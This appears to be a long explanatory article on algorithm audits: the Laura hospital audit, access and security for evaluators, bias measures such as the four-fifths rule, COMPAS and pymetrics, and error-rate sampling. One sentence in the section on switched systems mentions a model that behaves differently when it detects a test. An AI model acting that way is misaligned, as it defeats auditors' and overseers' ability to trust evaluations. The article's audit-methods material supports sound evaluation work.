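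Eticas could have avoided the problem by setting a minimum number of deaths per group in the analysis plan. Readers can discover this weakness because the bank published the full tables. If it had released only a summary, they could not have checked the finding about young women.

### From findings to repairs

After testing, the auditor rates the findings by how serious they are and how strong the evidence is. The Laura report doesn't rate its findings this way. It lists seven recommendations from the qualitative work and five from the data analysis, without ranking them or giving the system an overall grade, so a company with little time could start with the easiest repairs.

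Some of the unranked findings were well supported. Laura identified patients by bed number, which someone could combine with other data to work out who they were. The auditors recommended better protection, including encryption and a log of who had opened the records. They also found that hospitals didn't tell all their staff about the model's limits. At the hospital in the audit, the threshold for a warning was 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditors wanted medical teams to understand that a patient with a score of 0.068 is in almost the same danger as one with 0.070, though only the second triggers a warning.

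The auditee usually sees a draft before publication and can correct factual mistakes, but it can also press the auditor to soften the conclusions. Printing the auditee's reply beside the findings lets readers see what it disputes and what it has promised to fix. The Laura report contains no such reply.

In a later blog post, the IDB wrote that the company had volunteered for the audit and that the results informed its team about improvements. There seems to be no public record of which recommendations the company adopted, or of a second audit, so it is hard to know whether the audit made any patient safer.

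A re-audit should repeat the original measurements on fresh data, because a company can tune its system to do well on the old records. It should also look for new problems. For example, raising the number of warnings for one group would reduce missed deaths but give nurses more false alarms. Any re-audit of Laura would have examined a different version of the product, since Eticas audited one from 2017 while the company was already reworking it.

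### A recent attempt at a standard procedure

The IDB also publishes a general guide, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision Making or Decision Support Systems*, which cites ISO 19011, an international guideline for auditing management systems. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues presented a prototype assessment that outside professionals could apply to many kinds of AI system. It includes interview questions for six groups, from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. The questions cover the system from the first decision to use AI to monitoring it in operation. The assessor also collects data, code and documents.

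The assessor then grades each topic twice, once for how the team worked and once for the results, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". These grades lead to one of four overall ratings. The first is that the assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation. This is a sensible addition, because an organisation that withholds its data would get a report recording that fact, when otherwise there might be no report.

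Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and revised their questions between the two trials.

The interviews uncovered problems that statistical tests would have missed. A leader at the private firm said the tagging tool came about because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. A designer there said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, three successive teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge of early decisions was lost. One of the system's intended users wanted concrete information about its effects but found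 no way to get it.

The people who answered the questions had reservations. The same housing worker understood the framework in theory but found it so far from their usual way of thinking that the answers might not have helped. The worker added that people in need of housing, whom Kim and colleagues did not interview, might not understand the questions "at all".

Six specialists in auditing and governance also commented on the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. One called it too high-level, another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI, and a third could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

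These trials show that the interviews can reveal organisational problems. They provide little evidence about the other half of the method, because the researchers collected no data on model performance or other results. The team that designed the framework also ran both trials, so it is unclear whether two independent assessors would give the same system the same grade. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and call for long-term studies that check whether systems improve.

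### Auditing without permission

If an auditee refuses access, an auditor can sometimes work from published documents, provided the developer has published enough to reconstruct the system's method. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires did this for a system that predicted adolescent pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the laboratory found contamination in the training data and bias in the database.

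To audit an online service, researchers can also create simulated user accounts, often called sock puppets, that are identical except for one characteristic such as age, and compare what the service shows each account. They can use software to collect a site's pages automatically, which is called scraping. They can also ask real users to donate data, for example through a browser extension that records what appears in their feeds.

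Diakopoulos considers donated data stronger evidence than simulation because it captures what people experienced. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and when two volunteers see different things, a researcher cannot easily tell why. Simulated accounts let a researcher isolate a cause, but they behave less like people. An auditor with the resources for both might use donated data to find out whether a pattern exists and simulated accounts to explain it.

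All these methods carry legal risks, since most large platforms forbid fake accounts and scraping in their terms of service. In the United States, researchers feared that breaking such terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Christian Sandvig, who had helped bring the audit study to internet platforms, sued the government over this with other researchers in 2016. In 2020 a federal court concluded that their plan to test hiring sites with fake accounts would not violate the Act.

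That ruling did not stop companies from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. The same year, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch ended a similar project on Instagram after what it described as a threat from Facebook. Facebook gave privacy as a reason in both cases. The concern has some basis, because a donated feed can include posts by people who never agreed to take part, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to stop research it dislikes.

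Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue safety researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows agreed rules. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggest that independent institutions could help decide who qualifies. A voluntary promise still leaves out the companies that most need scrutiny. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring very large platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying certain risks to society.

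### Selected data and switched systems

When an audit is done with permission, however, the auditee controls much of what the auditor sees. It can supply favourable records, or a version of the system that its customers don't use. In a well-known example of the second, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

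A milder example occurred in AI in April 2025, when Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers. Meta had optimised that version for conversation and released a different one for download. Meta described the submission as experimental in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. People who chose the released model because of its ranking were relying on a test of a different version.

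Data can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how its users interacted with links, and in 2021 it admitted that the data was missing about half of its American users. It blamed a technical error. An Italian researcher had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published.

That discovery suggests that an auditor can easily check the auditee's data by comparing it with a source the auditee did not prepare for the audit. Laura's auditors could have asked the hospital directly how many patients it admitted in 2020 and how many died. A large discrepancy with the 2,874 records would have needed an explanation. Better still, an auditor can obtain the complete log and sample it at random, so that the auditee never chooses which cases to show.

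An auditor can check for a switched system by submitting the same inputs to the audit version and, through an ordinary customer's account, to the live one. Suppose a vendor's two versions disagree on 2% of résumés. If the auditor submits 200 randomly chosen résumés to both, the chance of seeing no disagreement is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2%. This method works well for software that always gives the same answer to the same input. Chatbots' answers vary, so the auditor has to compare patterns over many responses.

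A company can also provide a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the auditor can confirm that the hash in the live system matches the one from the audit, the model is the same. The hash doesn't cover settings stored elsewhere, so a hospital could change Laura's warning threshold without changing the hash. None of these checks deals with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, a problem that mainly concerns auditors of frontier developers.

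### Is deep access too dangerous?

Companies have serious reasons to limit what auditors see. A frontier model's weights are very expensive to develop, and anyone who copied them could run the model without paying for its development or keeping its safeguards. Training data and internal documents may contain trade secrets. Hospital records are private no matter who holds them. Thieves could also use an auditor's laptop or password to get access, and a small nonprofit auditor may have weaker security than the company it examines.

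Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed recent answer, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They examine outside evaluation of closed frontier models, whose weights are not public. They drew on consultations and three workshops, which together involved 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations and elsewhere.

They sort the dangers into seven categories. Three concern the model: theft of the weights, reconstruction of its abilities by other means, and tampering. Three are ordinary security failures: accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work is over. The seventh is bypassing the model's safeguards. A matrix then gives each danger an indicative severity for each of six types of access, ranging from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure.

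Safeguards are meant to match the access an evaluator is given. Under the principle of least privilege, evaluators get only the permissions their task requires, so someone testing a chatbot's answers couldn't download its weights. Permissions also expire after a set time, and data minimisation limits how much information is shared. Hurel and colleagues assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both, so evaluators have to secure their own systems as well.

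Casper and colleagues had earlier suggested ways for auditors to examine a model without possessing a copy. An auditor could run white-box tests through a remote connection while the weights stay on the developer's computers, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets, as they already do when financial auditors examine unpublished accounts. Since these arrangements are available, general security concerns are a weak reason to refuse all deep access, though they can be a good reason to set conditions on it.

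The severity ratings in the RUSI proposals rest on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that there may be risks that are not publicly known. Google, which supported the project, is a developer and so has an interest in rules that treat evaluators as a security risk. The framework also gives nobody a right of access, so a company could accept all of it and still decline an audit.

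Security rules can also weaken the checks against deception. An auditor who receives as little data as possible cannot draw an independent sample from the full log, and one whose access has expired cannot verify repairs. Similarly, in the Laura audit, Eticas protected patients by using anonymised records and keeping the hospital's name confidential, so no reader can compare the records with that hospital's published figures. One remedy is to let auditors work with the complete data on the auditee's own computers and take away only totals. The auditor, instead of the company, would then choose the sample without removing patients' records.

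## How do auditors measure bias?

An auditor with a sample of a system's decisions usually looks for bias by comparing how the system treated different groups of people. The comparison can start from the number of people in each group who applied and the number the system selected.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose the hiring tool recommends 120 of 400 men and 55 of 250 women, so the selection rates are 30% and 22%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 0.22 divided by 0.30, or 0.73. Under a US rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the rule as the dominant legal test for adverse impact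 in the United States. A ratio of 0.73 can lead to an investigation, but the employer may be able to show that the job requires the procedure.

The gap could also be luck. Auditors usually check this with a z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

In this formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups had equal chances, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result outside that range significant.

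| Applicants | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 men, 250 women | 30% and 22% | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| 80 men, 50 women | 30% and 22% | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 4.7 |

With only 80 men and 50 women, chance could easily explain the gap, though that doesn't show the tool is fair. With 10,000 of each, the tool passes the four-fifths rule even though 300 fewer women than men get a recommendation, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. An audit report should therefore give the counts and the significance test result beside the ratio.

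The rule is also lenient towards systems that accept nearly everyone. A tool that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has an impact ratio of 0.92, although it rejects women five times as often as men.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

Selection rates do not measure whether the system chose the right people. Researchers have therefore proposed several definitions of fairness, which differ in what must be equal between groups.

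Demographic parity holds when the system selects the same share of each group. The four-fifths rule is a relaxed version of it. Equalised odds holds when the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, so that a qualified woman is no more likely to be rejected than a qualified man. Calibration holds when, among people with the same score, such as 7 out of 10, the same share of each group is truly positive. When a system gives only a yes or a no, the corresponding test compares each group's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

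All of these sound reasonable, but a system usually can't satisfy them together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with simple arithmetic. In a group of N people with prevalence p, pN are truly positive, and the system catches a share of them equal to 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate, FPR:

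FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a system has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but prevalence is 50% in one group and 20% in the other. In the first group, the system catches 400 of the 500 actual positives and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it catches 160 of the 200 actual positives and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 negatives, a rate of 5%. Flags are correct 80% of the time in both groups, but someone who is actually negative is four times as likely to be flagged in the higher-prevalence group.

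The same system also fails demographic parity, because it flags 500 people in one group and 200 in the other. A system that made no mistakes would produce the same counts and also fail.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. The result concerns three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges and recruiters as much as to software.

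### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, software from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica got two years of scores through a public records request to Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters matched the scores to criminal records and counted who faced a new charge within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

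| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended, as recorded | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, which the last row supports. ProPublica answered that this measure reflects the perspective of judges who use the scores, which is very different from that of defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

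Both sides' figures were correct. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27% by Chouldechova's formula, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The difference in recorded reoffending is therefore enough to produce most of the gap.

The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that the effect of an error depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a high score means jail, unequal false positive rates mean that more innocent people in one group are jailed. If it means a place on a support programme, a false positive may be a benefit. A court could equalise the rates for COMPAS by using different cut-offs for Black and white defendants, but some people with the same score would then be treated differently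 because of their race. Auditors cannot settle that choice with statistics, but they can choose the measure before seeing the results and explain the choice in terms of whom each kind of error harms.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in the data. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders it had followed for less than two years, but excluded people with similarly short follow-up who had not reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake also inflated the positive predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were ProPublica's main evidence.

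### Passing overall and failing job by job

A tool can look fair or unfair on the same measure, depending on how an auditor divides the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest demonstration of this. The hiring platform pymetrics gave the researchers data on 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

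Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. The company tries to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact.

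Across all positions combined, the tool passes the four-fifths rule. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio is 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
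|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts are conservative. Running hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction that limits the share of false positives. Without it, they would have found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions.

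Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to such positions, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Popular accounts slightly misstate this result; Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, for example, gives 26% as the share of applicants.

An audit that pools results across different jobs can miss biases that run in opposite directions. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) gives Bana's example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the finance jobs. When the jobs are pooled, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. For finance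 jobs alone, the impact ratio is 0.6, and the difference in selection rates has a z-score of 2.9.

Pooling can also create a gap that no employer caused. If women apply mostly for jobs that few applicants get, their overall selection rate will be low even if every employer treats them the same as men. US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, which avoids both mistakes. However, the official example for New York City's bias-audit rule appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

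The study covers only one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads résumés. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also did not see whom the employers finally hired. Adverse impact in this sense is a reason to investigate an employer, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

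The same data show a harm that comparing groups would miss. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same calculation on an experiment in which other researchers had sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that those rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. When many employers use one vendor, an applicant's unlucky game results count against them at each employer. In a simulation with a realistic range of jobs, people needed to apply to 25 to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

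Differences can cancel out across the stages of a hiring process as well as across jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the auditors examined the whole process, they found five disparities, which came from the mix of vacancies, the keywords that staff chose, the platform's filters, manual shortlisting and the employers' own selection. The auditors argue that such hidden gaps are the rule in AI-assisted decisions. One agency is limited evidence for that claim, but the case shows why auditing the model alone may not be enough.

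### Small groups and missing data

Auditors can also miss bias if they check each characteristic separately. A system might treat women and Black people acceptably on average but treat Black women badly, a pattern made famous by *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of face analysis software. In the pymetrics data, an audit by sex alone would have found adverse impact against women in only 1.75% of positions. Yet 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%, so most of the adverse impact seems to reflect race rather than a disadvantage specific to women.

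Combining characteristics such as race and sex makes the groups smaller. If 1,000 people apply and 10% are Black, there may be 50 Black women among them. If the tool selects 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 18% to 45%, which is too wide to support a useful conclusion about bias. Adding age or disability could leave only a handful of people in each group.

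The impact ratio is also less reliable when there are many small groups. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest one, and the more groups there are, the more likely it is that one has a high rate by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. An auditor can reduce these problems by collecting data for longer, combining similar jobs, or choosing a large comparison group in advance. Combining jobs brings back the risks of pooling, so the report should also show the results for each job.

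Auditors often don't know which group people belong to. About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues left these people out rather than guess their race. They expect this to understate the total adverse impact, because some affected applicants go uncounted and some positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The percentages are less certain, since people who disclose their race may differ from those who don't.

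The usual alternative is to estimate. In US lending, analysts often combine a person's surname and address with census figures to calculate the probability that the person belongs to each racial group. This method can't be used on data without names, such as the pymetrics records. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) also showed that assigning people to their most probable group can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. For example, the method recognises Black people in mostly Black neighbourhoods more easily than those elsewhere, and the two groups may differ in income and in their chances of getting a loan. Auditors can instead ask people directly and promise to keep the answers from whoever makes the decision. This is slower but gives auditors something to check the estimates against.

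### Changing only the name

Auditors don't need demographic data if they invent the applicants and change only the name on each résumé, as researchers did in earlier decades with applications sent by mail. This method suits language models because auditors can have a model score thousands of résumés at little expense, and nobody has to decide which applicants are qualified.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five widely used models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned an identity to each résumé. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, and lower scores to Black men. With a fixed cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

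Auditors can easily miss a small difference in selection rates. If the true rates for two groups were 30% and 28%, the impact ratio would be 0.93, and an auditor would need roughly 8,000 separate résumés per group to have a good chance of a statistically significant result. Across millions of applications, though, a two-point gap affects tens of thousands of people.

These tests may not predict how models behave in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most bias in simple tests. But when the tests included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed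 no sign of this bias, and changing a candidate's college affiliation could produce it even when the name stayed the same.

In both studies, the models tended to favour women, but the results for Black men differed in direction. The studies used different models and prompts, so neither result should be treated as a fixed property of language models. A name test on a bare model is weak evidence about a hiring product built on it. The auditor should use the product's own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

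Even a realistic test covers only the cue that the auditor changes. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in an article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, warn that few aspects of a concept such as ethnicity are as easy to test as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination. The pymetrics models, for example, don't receive names as input, so a name test would find no effect, yet they had adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions. To learn how real applicants fare, the auditor still needs records of real decisions.

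### Predicting the wrong thing

All the error rates above depend on the ground truth. If the ground truth is biased, a system can do well on every measure calculated from it and still treat people unfairly. COMPAS may have this problem, because ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests or charges, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the records overstate how often Black people reoffend.

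The clearest case comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* identifies the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

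The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They could see the software's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict, and what later happened to the patients. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

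The software did not use race, and it was well calibrated for predicting the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, that care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared predictions with costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

But the programme was meant for patients with complex health needs. When the researchers compared the scores with measures of health, they found that Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

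The two results are compatible because Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor, even for people with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that more of the spending on Black patients went on interventions such as emergency visits, so equal spending did not mean equal need.

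To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced the healthiest white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Later accounts often misread this figure. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The original researchers tested that change separately, by training new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The share nearly doubled, but the gain was smaller than in the simulation that produced the 46.5% figure.

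Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that used the same input data and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was an experiment at the start of a longer collaboration, so the 84% does not measure any improvement in patients' care.

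An auditor can look for this kind of bias by asking what the system is for and comparing its scores with an outcome closer to that purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who chose the target and which alternatives they considered. Such a record would have helped in the child-welfare audit, where the developers kept the target that their model predicted best. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a statistical method that compares how readily a model learns each possible target for each group. Its developers report that it could identify the least biased target in the health-cost case from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. They already knew from Obermeyer and colleagues that cost was the biased target, so a new case would be a harder test. The method also needs data on an alternative target, and a hospital with only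 billing data has no measure of illness to compare with cost.

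## How do auditors check that outputs are correct and reliable?

A system can treat every group alike and still give too many wrong answers. To check correctness, an auditor compares a sample of outputs with the right answers and uses the results to estimate how often the system is wrong overall. To check reliability, the auditor must also test whether the system does as well when a question is repeated or reworded, or after an update.

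### How much does a clean sample prove?

If a random sample of n outputs has an error rate p, the margin of error at the 95% level is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n ]

If auditors find 90 errors in a random sample of 900 outputs, the measured error rate is 10% with a margin of about two percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. Halving the margin requires checking four times as many outputs. A random sample of 900 gives almost the same margin whether the system has produced a hundred thousand outputs or a billion.

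When the sample contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor had proved the system flawless. Auditors can instead use the rule of three, which gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

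| Claim about the error rate | Outputs needed with no errors | Outputs needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 | 475 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| Under 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

A single error raises the required sample size by more than half. The auditor should fix the sample size beforehand, because adding outputs until the result looks good produces a bound on the error rate that is too low.

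The outputs also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 30 questions 100 times each and finds no errors in the 3,000 answers. If the chatbot answers each question the same way every time, the sample contains no more information than 30 answers, which support only the claim that the error rate is under 10%.

### Sampling where errors cost most

A purely random sample mostly contains routine outputs. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimated that about 0.51% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app were about elections or voting. A random sample of 1,000 US conversations would include about five of these, far too few to show whether the chatbot gives voters the right deadlines.

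Auditors can divide outputs into categories and sample some categories more heavily, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose 1% of a health chatbot's answers concern drug doses. The auditor checks 500 of these and finds 50 errors (10%), then checks 500 other answers and finds 5 errors (1%). To get the overall error rate, the auditor weights each result by the category's share of all answers, which gives 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 5.5%, which is far too high for the chatbot as a whole and too low for the dose answers.

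Auditors can still miss rare, severe errors. Most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, according to the review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, an auditor has to check about 300,000 outputs, by the rule of three. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Showing that a system meets this target by observation alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

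Auditors therefore also search for severe errors directly. They can read complaints and incident reports, test unusual cases, or have people and AI agents red-team the system.

### Who decides what is correct?

Auditors can sometimes check a prediction against what later happened, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. They can check an answer about a voting deadline against an official record, and run generated code to see whether it passes a set of tests. For many other outputs, such as a summary of a patient's history, they have to ask experts, who may disagree.

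Two experts should first judge the outputs separately, without seeing each other's verdicts. The share of outputs on which they agree can be misleading if errors are rare. Suppose each of two reviewers marks 50 of 1,000 answers as wrong, and their verdicts match on 940. That sounds impressive, but they flagged only 20 answers in common, out of 80 that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

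κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of answers at random would agree on 90.5% of them. With observed agreement of 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.37, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The auditor can ask a third expert to settle the disputed answers, or calculate the error rate both ways. Here it is 2% if both reviewers must judge an answer wrong for it to count as an error, and 8% if one is enough. Leaving sampling error aside, a claim that the rate is below 10% holds either way, but a claim that it is below 5% holds only if both must agree. If the reviewers disagree because the criteria are vague, the auditor should rewrite the criteria and have the answers judged again.

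Many developers report results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an answer key. The key can contain errors. A review of τ-bench, a widely used benchmark that simulates customer service, found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues later removed the faulty tasks, the measured accuracy of AI agents rose significantly. The agents also looked less overconfident, because their correct answers were no longer marked wrong. Scores can also be too high, for example if an agent looks up the answers online or a developer trained the model on the questions.

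Even a benchmark whose answer key is perfect may not measure what people think it does. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), language models given descriptions of ten medical situations named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The study also had 1,298 members of the public work through the same situations, some of them using these models. Those who used a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used other sources, because users left out details or did not take up good suggestions. An auditor would therefore have to test a chatbot with patients to check a claim that it helps them.

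### Rare conditions and false alarms

Lower prevalence made the hiring tool's recommendations less trustworthy, and the effect is much larger for rare conditions. Suppose a tool catches 90% of true cases (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of non-cases (90% specificity). In a population of 10,000 with 1% prevalence, it produces these results.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
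| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms (about 8%) are right. A vendor could truthfully call the tool 90% accurate, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

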